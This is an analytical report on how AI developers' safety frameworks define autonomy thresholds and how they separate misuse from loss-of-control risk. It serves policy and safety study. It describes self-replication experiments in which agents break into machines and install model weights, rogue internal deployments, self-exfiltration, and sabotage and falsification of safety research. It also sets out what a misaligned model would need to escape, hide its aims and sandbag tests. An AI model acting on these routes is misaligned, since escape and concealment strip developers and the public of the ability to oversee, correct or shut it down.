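# Autonomy thresholds as shared indicators of misuse and loss-of-control risk

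## Autonomy as a capability, and the two actors who could use it

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state what safeguards a model needs if it has certain capabilities. Many of these capabilities are specific to one field, such as biology or computer security. An autonomy threshold is more general and concerns how much a model can do on a long task without anyone directing it. A criminal could use that ability, and so could a model that pursues aims nobody gave it.

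### One capability in two pairs of hands

Researchers speak of autonomous replication when a model can rent computers over the internet and run copies of itself on them, and every copy can do the same without human help. To make a copy, the model has to open an account with a company that rents out computing power, pass the company's identity check, pay, transfer its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), start the copy and keep it running.

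Suppose first that the order comes from a fraudster who wants a few hundred copies of the model writing scam messages day and night, on machines that the model's developer cannot switch off. The model rents the machines and copies itself onto them, and the fraudster collects the money.

The second case involves no fraudster. An engineer at the company that built the model asks it to run a long series of software tests and gives it a budget for extra machines. The model rents the machines and then, without anyone asking, uses some of them to run copies of itself, which keep running after the tests end. The individual steps could be the same as in the fraudster's case, so a cloud provider looking through its records might be unable to tell the two apart.

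Palisade Research demonstrated part of this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which tested a version of the capability in which AI agents (models that use tools and act in many steps) break into computers instead of renting them. An agent had to break into a target machine, transfer a model's weights and start a working copy, which then had to do the same to the next target. One chain ran across three machines. Earlier experiments had given the agent access to the target from the start. The researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the weights of a different model, Qwen3.5. It broke in and installed them in 81 per cent of attempts, a much higher rate than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved.

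Because the researchers set the task, these figures measure only ability, not whether Claude would copy itself unasked or how many people would ask it to. The Palisade experiment also did not test whether a model could replicate by renting cloud servers. Three months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks.

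### Thresholds, and the scores that warn of them

Bengio and colleagues describe safety frameworks as commitments that usually take an if-then form. If a model reaches a capability level the developer named beforehand, the developer applies certain safety or security measures. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

The level in the "if" clause is a capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main thresholds by tracing the foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for that harm to occur. A threshold is therefore a claim about what a model can do outside the laboratory, such as "The model can run copies of itself on rented computers and keep them going for a month without help."

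No developer can check a claim like that directly without creating the danger, so testers give the model tasks that resemble parts of the job, on machines they control, and count how many it completes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can connect such results to misuse risk by defining a threshold at which harm could occur and mapping it to a score on a set of tasks. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly before the real ones, so that a model does not cross a real threshold unnoticed between full assessments.

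Suppose a company has twenty replication tasks and treats twelve passes as the alarm. When a model passes twelve, the company's experts still have to judge how near it is to the threshold. Under Google's rules, they may conclude that it is still a long way off and move the alarm to, say, fifteen, which doesn't change the danger the company is watching for. Tests can also underestimate a model, because outsiders may put more effort than the company's own testers into drawing out what it can do. Google gives this as a reason for making its tests conservative.

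Whether a person or the model itself is acting matters only once the model has the relevant capability. A model that cannot run copies of itself, for example, cannot do so for a fraudster or on its own initiative. Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk because such a model should lack the capabilities that serious harm requires.

### What autonomy is, and three things it is not

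Autonomy here means a model's ability to carry out long, multi-step tasks without human direction. People also call a system autonomous because nobody supervises it, because it does things nobody asked for, or because it has many tools, but a model can fit any of these descriptions and have very little of this ability.

Whether an AI system works unsupervised depends on what people permit. A shop might let a simple chatbot approve refunds of under twenty pounds with no employee checking, even though the chatbot would fail at any job that took more than a few steps. Conversely, a company may require a person to approve every command that a very capable model proposes. The model keeps its full autonomy under this rule, because it could still work alone if someone removed the approval step.

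Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the study of propensities as the study of how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. For example, in a chess experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, which *SysAdmin* (2026) cites, researchers told AI agents to win against a chess program, and some agents that were losing tampered with the game to force a win. These agents had the capability to tamper, and using it when told simply to win showed a propensity.

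Affordances are the tools, access and permissions that a model has in a given setting, such as the refund chatbot's permission. Two products can use the same model but give it completely different affordances. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to replicate that a customer service chatbot lacks. If the operator closes the cloud account, the model keeps its ability to manage servers but no longer has access to any.

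The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to examine propensities and affordances as sources of risk alongside capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar division in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, using the terms means, motive and opportunity from criminal investigation. METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents at work inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

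In METR's view, limited AI capability was holding back the worst outcomes in early 2026, but METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. That is a fair argument for watching capability closely. The evidence has limits, however, because METR let companies redact non-public information and let any of them leave the exercise silently.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises the industry for often leaving it unclear whether a threshold refers to a model's raw capability or to its capability in combination with its surroundings, including the user's skill. A model that can complete an attack only with an expert's help might fall below a threshold on the first reading and above it on the second.

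### Misuse, misaligned models and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model for a malicious purpose and causes harm. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer and user did not intend. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system.

Misalignment requires neither hatred nor a plan, though the word "adversary" can suggest either. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned an aim that matched the intended one throughout training but not afterwards. Shah and colleagues also distinguish misalignment from mistakes. An agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line, unaware that the line needed maintenance, has caused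 harm without knowingly going against what its developer wanted.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model, but the term has no settled definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in the practice of other safety-critical industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of the leading definitions. The European code refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report is stricter, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If a model's copies ran loose on rented machines for a week before the cloud provider found and deleted them, the episode could count as loss of control under the European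 definition but probably not under the Safety Report's.

A person can cause loss of control, just as a misaligned model can. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI. The fraudster's copies might also keep replicating after the fraudster wants them to stop. Shah and colleagues describe a case involving both actors, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help it get its own weights out of the developer's systems.

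According to *SysAdmin*, loss of control requires a system with strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. A successful replication test is evidence only of capability. The Singapore document likewise treats such results as evidence about component capabilities, which doesn't show that current systems can cause full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that many evaluations report performance figures without linking them to loss-of-control risk.

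### A shared indicator

A capability test shows what a model could do, but not who would put that capability to use. The European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, also leaves the actor open. It uses one term for the removal of a model's weights from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". A company that has signed the code must report a serious breach of this kind within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether a thief took the weights or the model moved them itself.

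Developers use capability thresholds as indicators. An indicator is something people can measure that stands in for a danger they cannot measure directly, and it need not cause that danger. Fire services, for example, measure how dry a forest is. Dryness does not start a fire, but it means that one would spread, whether an arsonist or lightning started it. Autonomy is a shared indicator because developers can measure this one capability as a warning of both misuse and loss of control through a misaligned model.

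Safeguards against one actor may not work against the other, just as patrols in the forest may deter arsonists but have no effect on lightning. Identity checks and account bans work on people, but a model that pursues its own aims inside the company that built it has no customer account to ban. Limiting a model's access and closely monitoring its work don't stop a criminal who runs a stolen copy on private machines. A few measures help in both cases, as firebreaks do, and Google counts protecting model weights among them. For the rest, a developer whose model crosses an autonomy threshold has to know which actor it is preparing for, which the threshold alone doesn't show. One threshold might still trigger both sets of safeguards, or there might need to be a separate one for each actor.

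## How company safety frameworks have defined autonomy thresholds since 2023

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, had a single scale for autonomy, which OpenAI justified by citing both misuse and what a model might do by itself. Google set its first autonomy threshold five months later and justified it by misuse alone. Both companies have since dropped these thresholds, divided autonomy into narrower abilities, and moved most of those abilities under other headings, such as AI research and loss of control.

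### The replication threshold

The idea of autonomy thresholds began with autonomous replication. In 2023 researchers at ARC Evals, now called METR, published a report on what they named "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to replicate and to cope with new problems as they arise. They tested simple agents on twelve tasks related to this ability, and the agents completed only the easiest. The researchers suggested that such measurements could help developers decide on security, monitoring and alignment. They also warned that once a model could replicate and adapt, it might become much harder to set limits on what it could do.

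Adaptation is the harder half of the definition to meet. If a cloud provider changes its sign-up form, a program that copies itself by following fixed steps stops working, while a model that can adapt would look for another way to get a machine.

Anthropic included an autonomy threshold in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which sorts models into safety levels. A model could reach the third level either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic treated a 50 per cent success rate on a set of autonomy tasks as the sign of those capabilities. The same standard of safeguards applied in either case.

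The following month OpenAI told the British government's AI Safety Summit that it intended to track "autonomous replication and adaptation" alongside cyberattacks, persuasion and weapons of mass destruction.

### OpenAI's scale of model autonomy

By December OpenAI had widened the category with "Model autonomy", a heading in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that covers replication, adaptation and AI research. OpenAI acknowledged that its risk categories overlap, and said it had grouped some risks for efficiency and to keep the list short.

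OpenAI gave two reasons for including autonomy as a category. It wrote that autonomy lets people run misuse on a large scale, in operations that adapt to changing conditions and evade attempts to shut them down. It also called autonomy "a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement, and resource acquisition". Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems. OpenAI therefore used one capability as a warning sign for threats from both malicious users and the model itself.

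The scale had four levels, each with a reason.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly instructs it | The steps are clear and people can easily understand the outcomes |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server or finishing a paid freelance job; or do well-specified coding tasks in a small practice codebase | The model has a strong understanding of programming and a moderate ability to handle real-world errors |
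| High | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | AI research speeds up immediately, although the gains may be limited and the model still lacks free access to computing power |
| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably in the outside world with minimal instruction; or copy its own weights out past current security; or do AI research with no human help | People would find the model very difficult to control, or it could improve itself in a runaway cycle |

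OpenAI's rationale mentions malicious users in its first sentence and almost never again. Its reasons for the High and Critical levels concern faster AI research, models that adapt to people trying to shut them down, and runaway self-improvement. A scale built around misuse might have set a lower threshold, because a fraudster sending scam messages can pay for the servers and deal with some of the problems in person. A model at the Medium level could be enough for that, and OpenAI's rules allowed the company to release one.

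Another difficulty was that a model could reach the Critical level in any of three ways, so OpenAI could not have told from the rating alone which danger it faced. A model that could do AI research on its own but could not copy itself would have reached Critical, and so would one that could replicate but was useless at research. The replication wording, at least, applied whether a person or the model itself initiated the copying, because it allowed for a person who set the goal without listing the steps.

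OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or below. That rule fits misuse better than misalignment. Refusal training may lower a model's score by making it turn down dangerous requests, but the model could still have the ability if it later acted on its own. OpenAI described the levels as speculative and expected to refine them.

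### Google's threshold for misuse alone

Google stayed closer to the ability ARC Evals had described. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it set "Autonomy level 1" at the point where a model can acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware.

Google defined the whole autonomy domain as risks from the misuse of models that can act flexibly over long periods and in many fields. It reasoned that such a model's adaptability would allow harm in many ways, and that a model able to acquire more computing power could expand a harmful operation without running short of resources. Google added that this activity would be especially hard to contain if it were "misused or supported by well-equipped bad actors". "Supported" could also describe a model that acts for itself with human help, but Google did not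 develop the point.

Google's 2024 framework left misaligned AI to future work. Google wrote that protection against systems "acting adversarially against humans" might need new evaluations and control measures, which it might add in later versions. Google had a method for dealing with misuse but not yet for misalignment, so the framework's narrow rationale doesn't show that Google thought only criminals could exploit replication.

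Google's framework treated AI research as a separate domain from the start, unlike OpenAI's. It set one level at a model that could greatly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and another at a model that could automate the whole research process cheaply. Google again gave misuse as the reason, since malicious people could use such a model to build more powerful ones.

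Google described five levels of security and four levels of safeguards for deployed models, but left matching them to these capability thresholds for later. If a model had reached Autonomy level 1, Google would then have written a response plan for that case.

### Replication loses its own threshold

Anthropic was the first of these companies to give replication a smaller role in its policy. In October 2024 it replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but doesn't automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

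Anthropic instead tied its formal thresholds to a model's ability to do AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which has two research thresholds. The lower one is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger security, and Anthropic must also make a case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

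Google removed its autonomy domain in February 2025 and explained why in a footnote to version 2.0 of its safety framework. It wrote that a new section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its analysis suggested that autonomy called for no heightened safeguards on deployed models, and that security at about the second of RAND's five levels would be adequate. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

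This footnote is the most direct statement from any of the companies on how the two risks compare. When Google considered the actors separately, it found that misuse did not justify special safeguards for autonomy in its products, though it did not conclude that misuse was harmless. It recommended the same security level for autonomous models as for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties or carry out a major computer attack. Those other models also needed safeguards against misuse in deployment, which an autonomous model apparently did not. The framework doesn't include the analysis behind this judgement, so outsiders cannot tell which kinds of misuse Google considered.

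The new section covered what Google called "deceptive alignment", the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. It set two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, which is roughly the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. A model would reach the first when it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without added safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness here means the ability to find and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. For models at this threshold, Google proposed automated monitoring of their written reasoning. At the higher threshold, monitoring would no longer be enough to rule out the danger, and Google had no safeguard to propose beyond further research.

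These thresholds measure a different ability from Autonomy level 1. A model that can rent servers and run copies of itself, but does so openly and leaves a complete record, would have reached Autonomy level 1 but might fall short of the instrumental reasoning levels. A model with very little ability to manage servers might still be good at recognising and avoiding basic oversight. The standard of proof also changed. Under the old threshold, Google had to find that a model could replicate, whereas a model crosses the new ones when Google can no longer show that it is safe.

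Google also kept autonomy in two of its misuse thresholds. "Cyber autonomy level 1" applied to models that make complete attacks on poorly defended organisations much cheaper, for example by automating them. "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1" applied to models that can automate all AI research and development at a competitive cost.

### AI research as Google's new shared indicator

Version 3.0, released in September 2025, no longer included the cyber autonomy level. When announcing it, Google DeepMind (2025) explained in general terms that it had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that warrant the strictest handling.

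More importantly, Google took AI research out of the misuse section. It gave three reasons for watching models that speed up AI progress: the models might be better able to undermine human control, companies might deploy them more widely and so take greater risks, and outsiders who misused them might obtain or spread other powerful systems. In 2024 Google had used replication as a warning of misuse only, but by late 2025 a single capability, AI research, again served as a warning of both misuse and loss of control.

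In the same version, Google weakened the two misalignment thresholds. It labelled them "illustrative only" and set no security level or criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable, because its approach was still at an early stage. As a result, Google's framework had no binding threshold specifically for misalignment for seven months.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, merged the exploratory misalignment section with AI research. It also set a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, whose definition closely follows that of the first instrumental reasoning threshold. This is a tracked level, a new type of threshold for capabilities that could cause significant harm, but not on the most severe scale. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including during high-risk internal deployment, and adds safeguards if it finds the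 risk unacceptable. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the necessary propensities. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the higher instrumental reasoning threshold, which covered models that monitoring can no longer keep in check.

Google's change log records the merger without giving a reason. The framework describes the result as a tiered approach, in which misalignment risks may begin with stealth and situational awareness and could become severe, along with misuse risks, at the research thresholds.

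A model reaches the first research threshold when people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially over historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google may judge both partly from its own rate of progress, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

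Version 3.1 no longer has a replication threshold. Google says only that its assessments will have to consider general abilities such as agency and tool use.

### OpenAI divides autonomy in three

OpenAI split up its autonomy category in April 2025, two months after Google dropped its autonomy domain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as a "Tracked Category". OpenAI tests for it in every deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for models that cross a threshold. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

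OpenAI explained the division by five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks the capability behind it. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing tools must not be enough to cause it, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that self-improvement presented a distinct risk of this kind because AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that was hard to follow and had unpredictable consequences. The tests for self-improvement also differed from those for the other two abilities. OpenAI said its accounts of how long-range autonomy and replication would lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough.

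Replication was now defined as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". This definition explicitly includes both actors, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had mentioned them in separate sentences of a rationale.

In other respects the definition is much narrower than before. A model that could profitably survive and replicate would have been Critical in 2023, but under the 2025 definition it would also have to commit crimes amounting to severe harm, without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. The agents in Palisade Research's experiment, which spread by breaking into computers, would presumably come under OpenAI's cybersecurity category instead. A model that rented its servers and broke no laws might never meet the definition, however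 many copies it ran.

Replication does not trigger any safeguard either. The only response OpenAI lists is to make replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI also removed the old Medium level, which included renting a server, because it had found that the Low and Medium levels played no part in how it operated the framework.

Long-range autonomy has more practical effect. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause harm at its "High" level, such as a cyberattack. The response OpenAI lists is a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, for any model with High or Critical capability in a tracked field. Autonomy matters here because it adds to the risk from another dangerous ability. A model that knows how to attack computer networks but needs constant guidance is mainly a misuse problem, while one that can complete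 the attack alone might do so without a malicious user.

OpenAI set two thresholds for self-improvement. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. Models at this level require stronger security measures. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as indicated by either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development if a model reached Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards.

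OpenAI added propensity to the framework at the same time. It defined two other research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, by both ability and propensity, but it defined long-range autonomy and replication by ability alone.

### Meta's thresholds for losing control

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had no loss-of-control domain. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, added one alongside its domains for computer security and chemical and biological weapons. The change log gives no reason for the addition.

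Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world, with no feasible way to regain it. This resembles the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report. Meta looked for means of control that would have to fail before many of the resulting catastrophes could happen, rather than trying to list the catastrophes themselves, many of which it thought nobody could foresee. It chose its ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and to monitor the model afterwards, because it thought failures in either could be identified and measured.

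Meta treats autonomy as one of several warning signs. One of its checkpoints is the ability to consistently complete, without help, software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Others concern whether a model can change its behaviour when people are testing or watching it. A model that reaches any checkpoint goes on to harder tests, including research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta. Meta also looks at propensities at this stage. For example, it would want a model to score at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty.

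Meta's framework also sets no threshold for replication. Meta lists replication under emerging risks, as one way a model might acquire resources and escape containment, and says evaluation methods are too undeveloped to include such outcomes in the framework. It covers fraud under cybersecurity, where one scenario involves scams on a huge scale and a model that opens and manages tens of thousands of accounts with little human help.

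Meta expects cyberattack and weapons risks to come mostly from people who misuse a released model, but it thinks loss of control could happen with similar probability in any deployment, including an internal one. Checking a threshold only before public release would therefore be too late for loss of control during internal deployment.

The framework also lists "physical autonomy" among the emerging risks. This category covers deaths, injuries and damage from systems such as drones or water treatment plants. Meta allows that the harm could come from a model's own malicious behaviour or from an attacker who exploits the model. In its sample scenario, a person gives the model initial direction and nobody meaningfully supervises it afterwards.

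### Loss of control in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI introduced separate loss-of-control tiers in May 2026 for legal reasons. The tiers appear in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under AI laws. OpenAI said it had applied the relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory requirements. It still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, so it now has two documents that deal with autonomy.

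OpenAI uses its new document as its safety framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under European Union rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these risks to include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The European code of practice, which supplements the EU's AI Act, calls for a safety and security framework that covers "systemic" risks, including loss of control.

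OpenAI combined these rules in its own definition of loss of control, which can include some misuse even though it appears to concern misaligned models. If a fraudster gives a model a general instruction and the model then carries out thefts without supervision, its conduct could count as "autonomous conduct" that would be a crime if a human did it, just as it could if the model had begun the thefts unasked.

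The definition of loss of control has three tiers, which rise with a model's autonomy and ability to deceive. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks, though below expert level, and deceives only in narrow situations when prompted to. A Tier 2 model is broadly equal to an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for extended periods, and monitoring cannot reliably determine whether it is evading human control. OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include acquiring resources and expanding capacity against active countermeasures, which is the closest the tiers come to replication.

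Each of the upper tiers combines the ability to do long, difficult work with the ability to conceal it, but a model could develop one without the other. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a model belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2 if it can match an expert over a week of work but monitors catch it every time it tries to hide something. The choice of tier could matter for misuse, because a criminal with a stolen copy would benefit from the model's work and wouldn't face the developer's monitors.

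OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except those concerning self-improvement, and does not assign particular safeguards to each. Its general rule is not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. The document mainly covers models OpenAI has released, but also some internal deployments where a model might get around oversight.

The legal framework also sets a far lower bar for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars. If copies of a model spread across rented servers and did $5 billion of damage, the incident would pass the legal framework's financial threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

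### Revisions in the second half of 2026

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. The same day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company pointed to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The rating is partly about autonomy, since OpenAI describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

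Google has been slower to revise its framework, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as the latest.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. It also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should become relative to humans. Such limits would cap capability itself, whereas the autonomy thresholds in company frameworks only set conditions on it.

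## What a malicious user and a misaligned model each need from an autonomous model

A fraudster who runs copies of a model on rented machines may take the same steps as a model that does so unasked, but the fraudster doesn't need the model to take all of them. A harmful operation that lasts for weeks requires money, accounts, computing power and the model's weights. It also requires keeping a long job going, correcting errors, and either escaping notice or surviving attempts to shut it down. If a person handles any of this, the model doesn't need the ability to do it.

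### Money, machines and weights

The fraudster already has a bank account and identity documents, and can pay for the first servers from savings. A misaligned model that has left its developer's systems has no savings or legal identity, so it would have to earn or steal money, keep it somewhere and open accounts with companies that check their customers' identities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts the ability to earn or seize money and computing power autonomously among the capabilities that could undermine human control.

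The model would also have to keep paying for hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the rental price for its smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy costs $720 to $1,440 a month and two hundred copies cost at least $144,000 a month. A fraudster with some capital could run at a loss until the scams made a profit, but a model on its own would lose its machines soon after missing a payment, unless it was using computers it had broken into.

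A model that breaks into servers doesn't have to rent them, but it has fewer machines to choose from. The Palisade researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors, which few internet-facing servers have. A person can avoid this search because the smaller models in the experiment can run on a consumer graphics card at home.

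However, extra computing power may help the model more than the fraudster. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which profiles a rogue AI agent the way security analysts profile human adversaries, points out that an agent's capability grows with its computing power, which could help it acquire even more. Two hundred extra machines would give the fraudster two hundred more workers, but no more time or better judgement to manage them.

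The two actors differ most in their need for a model's weights. A fraudster can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, or use a stronger, closed model as a customer until the company closes the account. To keep itself running elsewhere, a misaligned model needs its own weights, which for a closed model are behind the developer's security measures. The Palisade researchers list this as an extra barrier for a rogue model, along with the larger and more specialised hardware that the most capable models may require.

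They also suggest that the model could get around the barrier by running a smaller, freely available model in its place. That would be enough for a fraudster, who only cares whether the messages get written, but it might not be for a misaligned model, because somebody else would have trained the substitute and it might not share the original model's aims.

### Long jobs, errors and takedowns

A person can also reduce the autonomy a job requires by dividing it up and checking each part, so a model that is unreliable by itself can still be useful to them. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. Working alone, the model would complete the job about 13 per cent of the time. If a person checks the work after every ten steps and has the model redo any block that failed, each block succeeds about 82 per cent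 of the time, and the model completes the job after about twelve blocks on average instead of the ten that perfect work would take.

A model could check its own work, but it would need to detect failures, find their cause and try another approach. This is much of what ARC Evals meant by adaptation. If a payment to a cloud provider fails, a fraudster can telephone the bank, but a model without human help has to detect the failure before the provider closes the account.

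METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries. This suggests that a malicious user would have to contribute those three abilities. An experienced criminal may have all of them, but a model acting alone could obtain them only by improving, or by persuading or paying someone to help.

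Persuasion would make the two sets of needs harder to tell apart, since a model that recruits an accomplice gains a bank account, a legal identity and someone to make phone calls. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that persuasion and autonomous replication matter for both misuse and loss of control, so tests of either ability can help assess both risks.

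Takedowns affect the two operations differently. If a cloud provider deletes every copy of the model it hosts, the fraudster can start again from a copy saved on disk. A model acting alone must already have working copies running elsewhere, because nobody will restart it. But police can arrest the fraudster and freeze the bank account, while a model that replicates for itself has no owner to arrest.

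For either actor, the spread of the weights may matter more than the model's own ability to survive. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if a dangerous model's weights become public and the model is small enough to run on unmonitored computers, preventing people from using it could become effectively impossible. Even if only a small group had received the weights, it would be extremely difficult for the authorities to verify that nobody had copied them further. An operation can therefore be very hard to end even if its model cannot resist shutdown, as long as enough people want to keep running the model.

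Both actors also need to avoid attention from outsiders such as banks, cloud providers and the police. The fraudster can decide how many messages to send and in whose name, so the model needs little sense of what looks suspicious, whereas a model acting on its own has to make those decisions. *Signals in the Noise* predicts that agents will vary in how well they avoid attention, with early attempts to gain power perhaps leaving obvious traces and more capable agents leaving fewer.

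### A model that starts inside the company

All of this assumes that the misaligned model has to operate on its own outside its developer's systems. Many models start in a much better position, because their developers use them internally to write code, run experiments and check other models.

An internal model runs on the company's machines and at its expense. Its weights are already loaded there, so it doesn't need to move them. If a job fails, engineers help fix it because they want the work done, and they have no reason to shut the model down while it seems useful. The company therefore supplies most of what the fraudster would supply. It may also let the model change code and data that other people and models depend on, whereas an outside customer can usually only send requests to the company's service.

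Such a model could do serious harm without escaping. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes internal agents that sabotage safety work to conceal their misalignment. An agent might falsify safety experiment results, insert dangerous aims into later models' training data, or fail to report harmful behaviour in a model it is supposed to check. Agents might also use computing power meant for experiments to run an unauthorised deployment of their own. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also treats sabotage of AI research, alongside the removal of weights, as a way for internal models to cause harm on their own initiative. Such sabotage could lead to loss of control because people would rely on false results when deciding whether a model needed correcting.

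A dishonest employee has much of the same access as a misaligned model, so the advantage comes from being inside the company. Clymer and colleagues include rogue employees among those who could cause these harms with internal agents. An employee who directs a model to commit sabotage can do the planning and hiding, while a misaligned model has to do both itself.

### Concealment and knowledge of the situation

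A model that serves a fraudster has nothing to hide from the fraudster, who assigns its work, can read its records and would probably prefer those records to be complete. A misaligned model inside a company has to hide its aims from the people who assign its work, since they can retrain it, restrict its access or switch it off.

Situational awareness matters for the same reason. A fraudster can tell a model most of what it needs to know about its circumstances in a sentence or two, including which accounts to use and what to avoid. A misaligned model can't ask its overseers whether they are watching, so it has to work this out itself. It needs to recognise a test to sandbag, which means performing below its real ability, and it needs to know when people are checking if it is to behave well only then.

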